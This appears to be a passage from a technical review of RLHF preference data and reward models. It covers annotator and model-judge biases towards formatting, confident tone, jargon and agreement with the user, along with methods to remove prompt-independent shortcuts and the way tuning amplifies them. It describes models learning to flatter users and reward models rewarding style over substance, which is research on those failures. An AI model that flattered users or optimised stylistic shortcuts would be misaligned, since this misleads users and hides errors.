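The two middle columns don't isolate the effect of formatting. Preferred responses were longer, so they had more room for lists, and a newer model might both use more bold text and give better answers. The columns also don't allow a fair comparison of people with GPT-4, because the two judged different responses from different models. Zhang, Xiong and colleagues conclude that GPT-4's preferences are typically stronger, which fits the figures for bold text, but the gap for exclamation marks was wider among people.

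The last column comes from a better test. The researchers removed each feature from 200 responses that contained it, then asked GPT-4 Turbo to compare each edited version with the original. With ties counted as half a win, the original would win 50% of the time if the feature made no difference. Its win rate was far above that for every feature. Removing a link might take away something useful, but removing bold text doesn't change the wording.

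Zhang, Xiong and colleagues ran the same test on six other models built to predict preferences. Five of them chose the bold version at least 77% of the time, so a bias towards bold text seems common among such models. Their choices on emojis varied widely, with one model choosing the emoji version 15% of the time and another 97%.

People like formatting too. Even at equal length, headings, lists and bold text were associated with a win rate 19 points higher on Arena, and in Community Alignment writing in prose instead of lists was associated with one 48 points lower. Community Alignment records who made each choice, so Movva and colleagues could estimate each feature's effect for each annotator. The preference for lists over paragraphs varied more between annotators than any other. Despite the average preference for lists, about 18% of annotators leaned towards paragraphs, and the strength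 of the preference differed by age, gender and education.

The evidence is mixed on whether model judges favour formatting more than people do. When Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite answers to be more structured, reward models chose the structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. Soumik found a gap between people and most model judges, using pairs that presented the same content in markdown (the plain-text code that produces headings, lists and bold text) and in ordinary prose. Two human annotators looked at 30 of the pairs and chose markdown 57% of the time on average. On the same pairs, four of the five model judges chose it between 73% and 97% of the time, and the fifth, GPT-4o, chose it 53% of the time.

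Thirty pairs and two annotators are too few for a precise estimate. Even if all 60 human judgements were independent, a 95% interval around the 57% would run from about 44% to 68%, and the judges' percentages come from only 30 pairs each. The 17-point gap could easily be chance. The 40-point gap is too large to be chance, but it shows only that one judge chose markdown more often than these two people did. Given how much Community Alignment's annotators differed over lists, another two people might have given a very different figure. The questions may matter too, since a list suits a question about the benefits of exercise better than one that needs an explanation with connected steps.

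The differences among the judges are better supported, because Soumik measured them on a larger set of pairs. Scored the same way as length, the preference for markdown was +0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, +0.72 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, +0.68 for Claude Sonnet 4 and +0.40 for Llama 3.3, but only +0.10 for GPT-4o. OpenAI's earlier GPT-4 Turbo chose bold text nearly nine times in ten, so models from the same developer can differ greatly. All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, and their successors would need new tests.

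### Confident tone

A confident tone is more worrying than bold text because it can hide mistakes. Hosking and colleagues studied this in 2023 using news summaries, product descriptions and answers to how-to questions, all written by models that are now long out of date.

In the first experiment, one group of annotators rated 900 responses for overall quality, as described earlier. A separate group marked whether each response contained any of ten errors:

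- harmful content
- poor grammar or spelling
- acting like a person or offering to do things a chatbot can't
- repetition
- refusing a reasonable request
- ignoring requirements for format or length
- irrelevance
- factual errors
- inconsistency with the prompt
- self-contradiction

Hosking and colleagues then fitted a regression to find how much the overall rating fell when each type of error was present. Six types lowered the rating, and refusals lowered it most. Factual errors and inconsistency with the prompt had much smaller effects. The other four types were too rare to tell much about.

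Annotators may have given factual errors little weight because they didn't notice them, rather than because they didn't care about facts. The error labels were also less reliable for facts than for refusals, with annotator agreement of 0.64 and 0.94 respectively on a scale where 1 is perfect. Unreliable labels make any error look less important in a regression, so they may explain some of the low weight on facts.

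Asking annotators about errors directly did not fully solve the problem. As an attention check, the researchers sometimes showed them a response that the same model had written for a different prompt. Annotators rightly marked these responses as irrelevant. They also marked them more often as factually wrong and self-contradictory, although a mismatched prompt can't make a response contradict itself. Once annotators had decided a response was bad, they seem to have expected other faults in it. Looking for errors also influenced the overall ratings annotators gave afterwards. These ratings followed the errors more closely than ratings from people who hadn't just looked for errors.

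The second experiment varied the tone. Hosking and colleagues told the models to respond either cautiously and uncertainly or authoritatively and persuasively, using an extra instruction that the annotators couldn't see. Two other instructions asked for very simple or very complex language. Separate groups rated 1,500 responses for quality, marked their errors, and rated their assertiveness and complexity. Since an instruction might change how many mistakes a model actually made, the researchers checked 300 responses for errors themselves. The table gives the percentage of responses that each group marked as containing an error.

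| Hidden instruction | Factual errors: annotators | Factual errors: researchers | Inconsistency: annotators | Inconsistency: researchers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1 | 12.5 | 8.5 | 14.6 |
| None | 4.3 | 20.3 | 5.0 | 15.2 |
| Authoritative | 2.2 | 24.6 | 2.6 | 19.3 |

The annotators found the fewest factual errors in the authoritative responses, where the researchers found the most. The researchers checked only about 60 responses per instruction, so the rise from 20.3% to 24.6% in their figures means little. They also acknowledge that their checks could be biased, because they knew what they were looking for. But neither problem is likely to explain why the two groups' figures differ by 22 points for authoritative responses and 5 for cautious ones.

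The annotators were told to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google. They received 60 pence for each pair of responses, and median pay across the experiments was over £13 an hour, which implies that they typically spent less than three minutes checking two responses for seven kinds of error. People with so little time have to choose which claims to look up, and they may well choose the ones that sound hesitant.

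Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with rated quality. This is weaker evidence of an unreasonable taste than it looks, because the annotators were rating how "assertive and persuasive" each response was, and a good answer is often persuasive because it is good. The strength of the correlation also varied between models, and Llama 2 sounded more assertive than other models with similar quality ratings.

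The hidden instructions give more direct evidence. Authoritative responses got slightly higher ratings than ordinary ones, and cautious responses got the lowest. But the cautious instruction also raised the share of refusals from 3.5% to 24% and made some of the other responses less useful. For example, one response to a question about making sloe gin disclaimed much knowledge of the drink and described how to make ordinary gin. Annotators were right to mark that response down. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence that confidence conceals errors than that people overvalue confidence for its own sake.

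Two newer datasets have a similar ambiguity, because their feature descriptions cover both responses that hedge and responses that avoid the question. Uncertainty or deflection went with a 14-point lower win rate in HH-RLHF, and cautious, noncommittal framing went with a 21-point lower one on Arena. In PRISM, where many prompts concern contentious subjects such as abortion, annotators marked down definitive opinions (−8), but marked down declining to give an opinion even more (−14). They wanted the model to engage with the subject and stay balanced, which is reasonable for contentious subjects but less reasonable for simple factual questions.

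### Technical language and vagueness

The results of two experiments on technical language seem to conflict. Hosking and colleagues found that the complexity of a response's language correlated with its rated quality (0.53), and that responses written in an expert's vocabulary got slightly higher ratings than ordinary ones. Bharadwaj and colleagues had GPT-4o rewrite ordinary answers with specialist terms, and people preferred the technical version in only 21% of pairs.

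The likely explanation is the amount of jargon. In one rewrite, exercise that "helps maintain healthy blood pressure and body weight" becomes exercise that "promotes adipocyte lipolysis for BMI normalization". Few people who ask a one-sentence question want that, and people who like an educated register don't necessarily like heavy jargon.

The four reward models chose the technical version 48% of the time, so they had no overall preference for jargon, but they penalised it much less than people did. Their training data may explain part of this. In a sample of 2,500 pairs from that data, annotators chose the response with jargon 54% of the time when only one response contained any. Technical terms in such data may often come with expertise, but a rewrite that adds them to a finished answer adds no expertise.

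Complex language had little effect on how many factual errors Hosking and colleagues' annotators reported, but it seemed to make them miss repetition. The annotators found repetition in complex responses 3% of the time, whereas the researchers found it 15% of the time. Both groups found very little in simple responses.

Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested vagueness, meaning answers that touch on many points without saying much about any of them. They had GPT-4o turn each answer to a set of questions about language-processing research into either a broad overview or a more specific answer of similar length. The reward models chose the vague version about 61% of the time, far more often than people did, and model judges showed a similar gap. The people were three of the researchers, because the questions needed expert knowledge. They knew what the experiment was about, and had chosen research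 questions because vagueness is clearly a fault in answers to them. Their judgments are a reasonable standard for those questions, but don't show how much vagueness ordinary users would tolerate.

### Agreement with the user

To study flattery and agreement, Bharadwaj and colleagues wrote 100 questions that express an opinion, such as "Isn't modern art just lazy compared to classical techniques?" They had GPT-4o rewrite the answers to validate the user's view and echo the user's wording, and told it not to overdo this. GPT-4o then removed the agreeable language from the rewritten answers to make the comparison versions.

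People chose the agreeable version about half the time, and the reward models chose it slightly less often. Three model judges (Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet) chose it about 75% to 85% of the time, the clearest gap between people and model judges in the study. Because a reward model and a model judge can err in different directions on the same feature, a developer can't assume that using one will expose the other's errors.

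The human figure probably understates how much people like agreement in practice. The annotators were reading praise of an opinion that wasn't their own, which a model had written and which was presented as a stranger's question. Someone who has just typed their own view that modern art is lazy may react differently to hearing that they're right. Arena's voters judge replies to their own prompts, which makes their votes more realistic on this point but also more easily swayed by flattery.

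Movva and colleagues found a related preference in Community Alignment, where responses that framed things optimistically and left out criticism had a 12-point higher win rate. An optimistic response does not necessarily agree with the user, and the prompts were largely requests for advice, where some encouragement may be useful. On Reddit, by contrast, comments that took a critical stance and stressed harms did better.

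### Preferences that reverse between datasets

The seven sets of features came from separate searches, so they are hard to compare directly. To compare the datasets on the same features, Movva and colleagues picked 12 fairly general ones and had a model mark which response had more of each in 10,000 random pairs per dataset. The direction of several effects differed between datasets. Flippant jokes raised the win rate on Reddit and Arena but lowered it in HH-RLHF. Arena's voters strongly favoured an informal tone, but PRISM's annotators disliked it more than any of the other 11 features. Direct answers and structured formatting did well across the datasets.

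The datasets disagreed most sharply about refusals. HH-RLHF and PKU-SafeRLHF annotators mostly preferred responses that refused harmful requests, while Arena voters disliked refusals more than any other feature. In the Arena pairs where this feature was strongest, the researchers found models correctly refusing toxic requests and voters choosing the model that complied. Reversing the votes on the 1,000 strongest examples changed the ratings of 16 of 30 models by at least 50 points on a chess-style scale, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet gained 112. This is a drastic correction, because it records voters as preferring the response they rejected, but the shifts are large compared with the gaps between neighbouring models on a leaderboard.

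These reversals have at least two possible causes. The annotators may have different tastes, or the same people may want different things in different settings. For example, people may welcome a joke in a forum thread but not in a conversation about religion. Comparing the datasets can't separate the two explanations, because each dataset has its own annotators and prompts.

How a dataset's responses are produced also limits which tastes it can reveal. If every response has the same tone, for example, annotators can't express a preference about tone. PRISM's responses came from 21 models and differed in tone and in whether they answered at all. Community Alignment had one model write four responses with deliberately different values, so they differed more in content.

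The 34-point penalty for sustainability in Community Alignment shows how a sensible judgement about particular prompts can look like a general taste. The examples suggest that annotators were penalising irrelevance, which is a matter of task quality. When someone asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, the losing response put sustainability first and recommended renting or buying second-hand. Someone else wanted help building a first website and got advice about the environmental impact of web hosting. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely explanation, because three quarters of the annotators described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning. The same feature might have helped if the prompts had asked about greener living.

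An average effect over a whole dataset can't distinguish these cases. Among the features here, bold text is the best candidate for an input-independent preference, because GPT-4 Turbo and most of the other preference models favoured it even when the words were identical. Refusal is a poor candidate, since whether a refusal is right depends on the request.

Movva and colleagues tested how much the prompt matters overall by predicting annotators' choices from embeddings of the responses alone, then adding the prompts. On an accuracy scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the responses alone scored 0.717 on average, and adding the prompt and its interactions with the responses raised this only to 0.726. This small gain may understate how much annotators' choices depend on what the user asked, because a response usually reveals the request. For example, if a response begins by planning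 a trip to Rome for under $1,000, a prediction based on the response alone can still draw on what the user wanted. In HH-RLHF, the prompt made more difference, raising the score from 0.647 to 0.674.

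## How reward models learn preferences that ignore the prompt

Movva and colleagues could predict annotators' choices almost as well from the responses alone as from the responses and the prompt together. A reward model trained on such choices can also learn to rely on the responses alone. It receives the prompt along with the response, but the usual training objective does little to make it use the prompt.

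### Why the loss doesn't require the prompt

Write $y_w$ for the response an annotator chose, $y_l$ for the one the annotator rejected, and $\sigma$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. The penalty for one comparison is

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$$

Suppose the reward model ignores the prompt, so its score is a function $g(y)$ of the response alone. The penalty can still fall almost to zero, as long as $g$ scores each chosen response much higher than the rejected one. With a gap of 5 on every pair, the average penalty would be 0.007.

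The data rules this out only if annotators saw the same two responses under two prompts and chose a different response each time. $g$ could not predict both choices correctly. Its loss would be lowest if it gave both responses the same score, and that loss would be 0.69 per comparison, the same as guessing. Preference datasets rarely contain such cases. Mao, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Information-Theoretic Reward Decomposition for Generalizable RLHF* that there are vastly more possible responses than any dataset can hold, so each pair typically appears with a single prompt.

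A reward model that memorised a score for every response would be useless on new ones, but one that learned a feature shared by many winning responses could still use it. *RRM* (Liu, Xiong and colleagues, 2024; a different team from the one behind RoSE) gives the example of a dataset in which 80% of the winning responses are the longer of the two. A reward model could reach 80% accuracy on it by counting words. Such a model would minimise its average penalty, at 0.50, by scoring the longer response 1.39 higher. It would also be about 80% accurate on held-out comparisons from the same source, so the usual check for overfitting would not detect the problem.

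A pair also affects training less as the gap between its chosen and rejected scores widens. The gradient of the loss with respect to the gap has magnitude $1 - \sigma(\text{gap})$, which is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and about 0.05 when the chosen response leads by 3. Once the reward model has opened a wide gap on most pairs using length, it learns little from those pairs about what the prompt asked for.

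This shows only that a reward model can neglect the prompt. In the 80% example, the prompt might still help with the remaining 20%, and developers build reward models on language models that are good at reading prompts.

### What happens when the prompt changes

Mao and colleagues tested QRM-Llama3-8B, a strong open reward model, on two of the datasets it was trained on. They computed the gap between the rewards for the chosen and rejected responses, first with the original prompt and then with other prompts drawn at random from the same dataset. The gaps stayed centred near their original values.

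Two summaries of a library notice are equally useless to someone who asks how to bake bread, so a reward model should give them nearly the same score. But nearly every response in training and normal use is on topic, so a reward model could behave oddly on mismatched prompts and still work well on ordinary ones. Mao and colleagues also illustrate the effect with only one reward model, which leaves open how common it is.

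In *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) ran a test closer to normal use. They took good responses and produced two long versions of each, one that stayed on topic and one that drifted slightly from the question while remaining polite and fluent. An ordinary reward model built on Gemma-2-9B, an open model from Google, scored the on-topic version higher only 50% of the time. *RMGAP* (2026) argues that standard benchmarks miss this kind of failure, and provides 1,097 test cases for whether reward models adjust to the specific demands of a user's request.

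### What reward models learn instead

Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for the features that reward models rely on in PRISM and in the English part of Community Alignment. For each dataset, they trained 25 small reward models on different subsets, so that 20 models trained on any given pair of responses and the other five did not. They then compared the average probability that the two groups gave to the annotator's choice. If the 20 models gave it 90% and the other five gave it 40%, the 20 must have memorised something about that pair.

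They held out all of an annotator's choices together, so the "unfamiliar" data comes from new people and new conversations in the same dataset. A different dataset would be a harder test.

In PRISM, where the responses came from 21 language models, the best predictor of memorisation was which model wrote a response. The reward models weren't given this information, so they must have picked it up from style. When the annotator had rejected a response from a generally popular model, the reward models did much worse on unfamiliar pairs and moderately worse on pairs from their own training data. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models had learned to favour certain models' writing and had memorised the exceptions.

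Favouring a popular model's style is a reasonable way to guess which response users will prefer. The reward models ranked the 21 models much as the users did (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85), and some of the models were presumably better. But it helps little in reinforcement learning, where a single model writes all the responses.

Community Alignment's responses all came from one model, so the reward models could not have relied on which model wrote a response. They still did much worse on unfamiliar choices by annotators with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these annotators did not differ from the others in their English or in the topics they discussed. Unlike the others, however, nearly all of them had joined in a second wave of recruitment, which aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues conclude that the reward models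 had memorised an accident of how the dataset was built. But education and recruitment wave overlap almost completely in this data, so the reward models may instead have struggled with a real difference in what these people wanted.

Length and compliance with the request influenced the reward models more on unfamiliar pairs of responses than on pairs from training. The models had learned to favour longer, compliant responses, and had to memorise the cases where an annotator preferred a refusal or a one-word reply.

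The study probably overstates how much a typical reward model memorises. Verhoeven and colleagues trained for three passes through the data to study memorisation, although accuracy on held-out data was best after one pass and then fell, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community Alignment. Their results are also correlations, and each pair's score on unfamiliar data comes from only five reward models. For a harder test, they recommend holding out whole groups of users or whole language models. They note that reward models did markedly worse on RewardBench 2, a newer benchmark whose developers had removed prompts that resembled common training data.

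### Measuring the prompt-free part of a reward

Mao and colleagues turned their prompt-swapping test into a measurement by splitting the gap between two responses' scores into a prompt-free part, which is the same whatever the prompt, and a prompt-related part, which is the rest. This resembles the earlier division of a judge's score into taste and task quality, but it is applied to a reward model, which can easily score responses under any prompt in a way that an annotator can't.

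Let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap between two responses under prompt $x$. The prompt-free gap is the number $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ for which

$$\sum_x w(x)\,\sigma\big(\Delta(x) - \Delta_{\text{free}}\big) = \frac{1}{2}$$

The weights $w(x)$ add up to 1 and reflect how likely each prompt was to produce this pair of responses. After subtracting $\Delta_{\text{free}}$, each response wins half the time on average across the prompts, so any remaining preference must come from the particular prompt.

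Mao and colleagues derive this condition from information theory. They require that the preferences implied by the prompt-related part carry no information about which response the reward model prefers on average. A part that always favoured the same response would meet that requirement trivially, so they also require its preferences to be as evenly balanced as possible.

Take the two summaries of the library notice, and suppose a reward model gives summary B (smooth, nearly empty) these leads over summary A (terse, complete) under three equally weighted prompts:

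| Prompt | B's lead | Prompt-free part | Prompt-related part |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise the notice | 0.5 | 1.5 | −1.0 |
| Write about the repairs for the library newsletter | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Reassure residents who are annoyed by the closure | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

The value 1.5 can be found by repeatedly halving a range that contains it, because the average in the condition falls steadily as $\Delta_{\text{free}}$ rises. If all rewards lie between −4 and 4, the range runs from −8 to 8. At the midpoint, 0, B wins 79% of the time on average, so the answer is higher. At 4, B wins 10% of the time, so the answer is lower. B wins 39% at 2, 61% at 1, and exactly 50% at 1.5, where the search stops. The reward model scores B higher under all three prompts, but for the summary, the part of the reward difference that depends on the prompt favours A.

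The condition averages probabilities rather than rewards so that one extreme prompt can't dominate the result. If B's lead under the third prompt were 12.5 instead of 2.5, the plain average of the three leads would rise from 1.5 to 4.8, but the prompt-free gap would rise only to about 2.2.

The prompt-free gap depends partly on the weights the researcher chooses. When Mao and colleagues can't calculate how likely a prompt was to produce a pair, they give the original prompt a fixed weight and divide the rest equally among randomly chosen prompts. In the example, a weight of 0.8 on the summary prompt and 0.1 on each of the others reduces the prompt-free gap from 1.5 to 0.76. With all the weight on the summary prompt, the entire lead of 0.5 counts as prompt-free.

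A large prompt-free gap isn't always a fault, since some general preferences, such as for correct spelling, are reasonable. Mao and colleagues accept that the prompt-free and prompt-related parts may not simply add up in a real reward model, so they use the prompt-free gap to choose training pairs rather than using the prompt-related part as a score.

### Training on pairs that taste can't explain

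As training goes on, the method computes each pair's prompt-free gap, which is the chosen response's prompt-free score minus the rejected response's. The reward model trains on pairs where this gap is small or negative, and the rest go back into the pool for later. If an annotator chose summary B, the gap would be 1.5 and the pair would probably go back into the pool. If the annotator chose A, the gap would be −1.5 and the reward model would train on the pair immediately, because its general preferences favor B, the rejected summary. A weakness is that an annotator who picked A by mistake would produce the same gap.

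Mao and colleagues first tried this on Reddit comparisons they had selected so that the longer response won 80% of the time. Ordinary training quickly widened the prompt-free gap in favour of longer responses, while their method kept it near zero. Because the method selects pairs by this gap, that result is partly built in, so they also used RewardBench, which tests whether a reward model scores the better of two responses higher. Their method raised average accuracy from 50.6% to 55.8%. Guessing would score 50%, so the ordinary reward model, which had only a billion parameters, had learned almost nothing that carried over to the benchmark.

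A second experiment used training data that should make it impossible to ignore the prompt. For half of the Reddit pairs, it added a copy with the opposite winner and an extra instruction in the prompt, to be as long or as short as possible, which justified the reversal. Ordinary training still produced a reward model dominated by its prompt-free part, and it scored 46.4% on RewardBench. The paper's method scored 51.6%, about the same as ordinary training without the added copies (52.0%). So conflicting pairs don't guarantee that a small reward model will learn to use the prompt, even when lowering the loss requires it.

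The gains were larger on realistic data. With 300,000 pairs from a standard mixture of preference datasets, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 72% to 82% for a reward model built on Llama 3 8B and from 66% to 75% for one built on Mistral 7B. These gains are only indirect evidence that the reward models relied more on the prompt. Each pair of responses in RewardBench also comes with a single prompt, so better general preferences could raise accuracy too.

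### Adding responses to other prompts

Liu, Xiong and colleagues changed the training data instead. Their method, RRM (robust reward model), gives each prompt four extra responses, taken from two other examples in the dataset. Together with the prompt's own two responses, that makes six responses and 15 possible pairs, one of which is the original comparison. They label the other 14 by rule:

- In eight pairs, one of the prompt's own responses faces a borrowed one, and the prompt's own response wins, even if annotators had rejected it in the original comparison.
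- In six pairs, both responses are borrowed, and the result is a tie.

Suppose bold text is common among winning responses. In the new pairs, a borrowed response with bold text loses to a plain one that answers the question, so bold text predicts the winner less well. The ties train the reward model to score two irrelevant responses equally, however different their styles. QRM-Llama3-8B did not do this when Mao and colleagues swapped its prompts.

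Many of the new pairs are too easy to be much use in training. Liu, Xiong and colleagues therefore ran an ordinary reward model on a random half of them and kept those where its predicted probability was off by at least 0.2. This expanded the training set from 700,000 pairs to 2.4 million. A Gemma-2-9B reward model trained on the larger set scored 84.15% on RewardBench, compared with 80.61% for the ordinary one.

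They also created an artificial preference by adding "Sure, here is the response:" to the start of 10% of the winning responses before training. They then had both reward models pick the best of 8 or 64 new responses, some of which began with the same phrase. The ordinary reward model picked responses with the phrase more often than RRM did.

Liu, Xiong and colleagues argue that the added pairs remove any effect of features that don't depend on the prompt. This seems too strong, because the method leaves the original comparisons unchanged. If annotators always chose the longer response, a reward model could learn to prefer whichever response is on topic, to call a tie if neither is, and to prefer the longer one if both are. That rule fits every original pair and every added one. It would also pass the prompt-swapping test, since the preference for length would disappear whenever the prompt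 didn't match. But in normal use both responses are on topic, so the model would prefer the longer one as strongly as before.

In practice, the added pairs weakened the preference for length. When the two reward models picked the best of eight responses from the same language model, the ordinary one's picks averaged 3,072 characters and RRM's averaged 1,770. Although the data allowed RRM to learn the rule above in full, it evidently didn't, perhaps because the rule is more complicated than a weaker preference for length everywhere.

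### Recovering the prompt from the response

Lu and colleagues reasoned that a reader should be able to infer the question from a good answer. They collected 20,000 prompts with four responses each, one from an existing dataset and three written by different language models. They turned each prompt into an embedding and used a sparse autoencoder to turn each response into a list of features. They trained a simple decoder to predict the prompt's embedding from the response's features. Because the four responses to a prompt differ in style but share a subject, the decoder should learn to rely on the subject.

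The decoder's error measures how far a response strays from its prompt. Lu and colleagues tested this by having GPT-4o mini rewrite 300 good responses to be either longer or more flattering, without changing the facts. The original had a lower error than the rewrite 87.7% of the time. But when they compared pairs of responses that annotators had judged, the chosen response had the lower error only 48.7% of the time, no better than chance. Lu and colleagues see this as a sign that the error provides information that human choices don't. It also means that the error can't be used to tell which of two ordinary responses is better.

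They use the error $s(x,y)$ to adjust the loss:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) + k\,[s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)]\big)$$

Here $k$ sets the strength of the adjustment. If the chosen response has the lower error, the bracketed term is negative, and the reward model must produce a wider gap to reach the same penalty. If the chosen response has the higher error, style may have swayed the annotator, and the reward model learns less from the pair.

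Lu and colleagues prove that the best possible fit under this loss is the ordinary reward minus $k$ times the error. The loss is the ordinary one with $r + ks$ in place of the reward, so at the best fit $r + ks$ must equal the ordinary reward. Because the ordinary reward is still part of the learned reward, the method offsets only tastes that lead a response away from its subject. A taste for bold text, for example, would survive in full unless bold text also made the prompt harder to recover.

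Length was among the tastes the adjustment offset. Given longer and shorter versions of the same response, the ordinary 9-billion-parameter reward model split its choices about 75 to 25, which Lu and colleagues attribute to a bias towards length. With the adjustment, the split was close to even. The adjusted model also preferred the on-topic version to the one that drifted in 64% of cases, up from 50%.

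On RewardBench, accuracy rose from 83.22% to 86.83%, counting every pair equally. The table shows the results by category, with a simple average of the four categories for comparison with the results of Liu, Xiong and colleagues. Lu and colleagues also trained their own version of RRM.

| Reward model (all built on Gemma-2-9B) | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
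| Liu, Xiong and colleagues: ordinary | 97.8 | 51.5 | 78.5 | 94.6 | 80.6 |
| Liu, Xiong and colleagues: RRM | 96.5 | 65.6 | 83.9 | 90.6 | 84.2 |
| Lu and colleagues: ordinary | 96.4 | 63.4 | 89.7 | 82.9 | 83.1 |
| Lu and colleagues: RRM | 97.2 | 68.0 | 81.0 | 91.4 | 84.4 |
| Lu and colleagues: decoder | 94.7 | 68.9 | 88.2 | 89.9 | 85.4 |

RRM improved the average score and the score on hard chat questions in both studies. In the original study, it also helped with safety but hurt reasoning, while in Lu and colleagues' version it did the opposite. Lu and colleagues used a tenth of the data and a reward model that scores each response separately, whereas the original model read both responses together and chose between them. Still, results that change this much suggest that a gain in one category may not carry over to another developer's reward model.

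The decoder's lead over RRM is small, and Lu and colleagues chose $k$ by comparing RewardBench scores, which favours their own method. On a smaller, 2-billion-parameter reward model, RRM scored slightly higher than the decoder when every pair counted equally (75.5% against 74.5%).

Lu and colleagues acknowledge two further problems. The method tends to penalise refusals because they can look off topic, though a refusal is often the right response to a harmful request. They switch off the adjustment for the most extreme pairs, about 7% of the data, but safety accuracy still fell slightly. The decoder also can't detect a false answer that stays on the subject. In the library example, a third summary with the wrong reopening date would still be about the closure.

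### Penalising features chosen in advance

Other methods require the developer to list the unwanted features first. In *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*, Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) train a second network to predict a listed feature, such as which response is longer, from the reward model's internal state. They then penalise the reward model for containing the information that allows this prediction. Earlier methods mostly removed linear correlations with length, whereas this one can also handle nonlinear ones. Li and colleagues apply it to length, formatting and flattery.

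In *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning*, Ye, Zheng and Zhang (2025) handle several listed features at once with two changes to the loss. One penalises any correlation between the reward and a listed feature within each training batch. The other requires a wider gap between the two responses' rewards when their listed features are similar, which pushes the reward model to rely on some other difference between them.

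These methods can handle the case that RRM does not, where both responses are on topic and one is merely longer. But they do nothing about tastes that nobody thought to list, such as the preference for particular models' styles that Verhoeven and colleagues found. They can also remove useful information. In RoSE, the systems that wrote longer summaries tended to include more of the reference facts, so a reward model that had to ignore length entirely would lose a useful clue about content, unless it learned to check the content itself.

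## How tuning spreads a small taste across a model's responses

These methods weaken a reward model's tastes but don't remove all of them. Reinforcement learning can then turn a small remaining taste into a large change in how a model writes. If annotators choose lists over equally good prose slightly more often than not, the tuned model may use lists in most of its responses.

Reinforcement learning maximises the average reward minus a penalty, set by $\beta$, for moving away from the starting model. For each prompt, the best possible model under this trade-off is

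$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}}{Z(x)}$$

The formula multiplies the starting probability of each response by $e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. It then divides by $Z(x)$, the total of these products over all responses, so that the probabilities add up to 1. To check that no other model does better, one can rewrite the penalised reward of any model $\pi$ as

$$\beta \log Z(x) - \beta\, D(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$$

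Here $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. It is never negative and is zero only when the two are the same. The first term doesn't depend on $\pi$, so the maximum comes when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20% of its responses to a prompt, and that lists and prose do the task equally well. The reward model gives lists a bonus of 1, and $\beta$ is 0.5. Tuning multiplies the weight of each list by $e^2$, or about 7.4, and leaves the weight of prose unchanged. Lists now have a total weight of 1.48 against 0.8 for prose, so their share rises to 65%. The average reward goes up by 0.45, and task quality stays the same.

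A bonus of 1 means that annotators choose a list over equally good prose 73% of the time, which is a fairly strong taste. But the result depends only on the bonus divided by $\beta$, so with a $\beta$ of 0.05, a bonus of 0.1 would have the same effect, even though annotators with that smaller bonus choose the list only 52% of the time. These figures describe the optimum, which real training moves toward but usually doesn't reach.

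### Why the shift appears on every prompt

The bonus depends only on the response, so it multiplies the odds of a list by 7.4 on every prompt, including kinds of prompt annotators never saw. The resulting share of responses with lists depends on how often the starting model used lists for that prompt. The last column assumes a list makes the response worse by 0.5 on the reward scale.

| Lists before tuning | After, if lists are as good as prose | After, if lists are worse by 0.5 |
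|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 3% |
| 20% | 65% | 40% |
| 50% | 88% | 73% |
| 80% | 97% | 92% |

Tuning makes lists more common even on prompts where they lower task quality, because the bonus for a list outweighs any loss smaller than 1. Lists would become rarer only where the loss is larger than that. The effect is small where the starting model almost never writes lists, since a tiny probability multiplied by 7.4 is still small.

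### Penalty strength, best-of-n and repeated rounds

Raising $\beta$ from 0.5 to 1 would limit the share of lists to 40%, and lowering it to 0.25 would increase the share to 93%. But a stronger penalty limits real improvements just as much.

A developer can also use a reward model without training the language model further. In best-of-n selection, the language model writes $n$ responses and the developer keeps the one with the highest reward. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, describe this as another reweighting. If a share $u$ of the language model's responses score no higher than a given response, selection multiplies that response's probability by $n u^{n-1}$. With eight samples, a response at the 90th percentile becomes 3.8 times as likely, and one at the median becomes a sixteenth as likely.

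Best-of-n uses only the order of the rewards. If all the responses to a prompt were equally good, even a tiny bonus for lists would make a list win whenever at least one sample was a list. If 20% of samples were lists, a list would win 59% of the time with four samples, 83% with eight and 97% with sixteen. Differences in quality make the effect smaller, because a good enough prose response can beat a list.

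Repeated rounds of tuning can compound a taste. If a second round starts from the tuned model, keeps the same bonus, and measures the penalty from this new starting point, the multiplication happens again. The share of responses with lists rises from 65% to 93%, and a third round raises it to 99%. If the penalty is measured from the original model instead, the optimum stays at 65%. Collecting new comparisons helps if the bonus came from an error in the reward model, but not if annotators really do like lists. Once nearly every response has a list, few pairs include a response without one, which makes it hard to tell whether annotators are tired of lists.

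### When tuning amplifies a bias in annotators' choices

Every list in the example got the same bonus. For the general case, Shapira and colleagues prove that tuning to the optimum changes the share of responses with some feature by

$$\frac{\mathrm{Cov}\big(g,\; e^{r/\beta}\big)}{Z(x)}$$

where $g$ is 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest, and the covariance is over the starting model's responses. The feature spreads if the responses that have it also have a higher average $e^{r/\beta}$.

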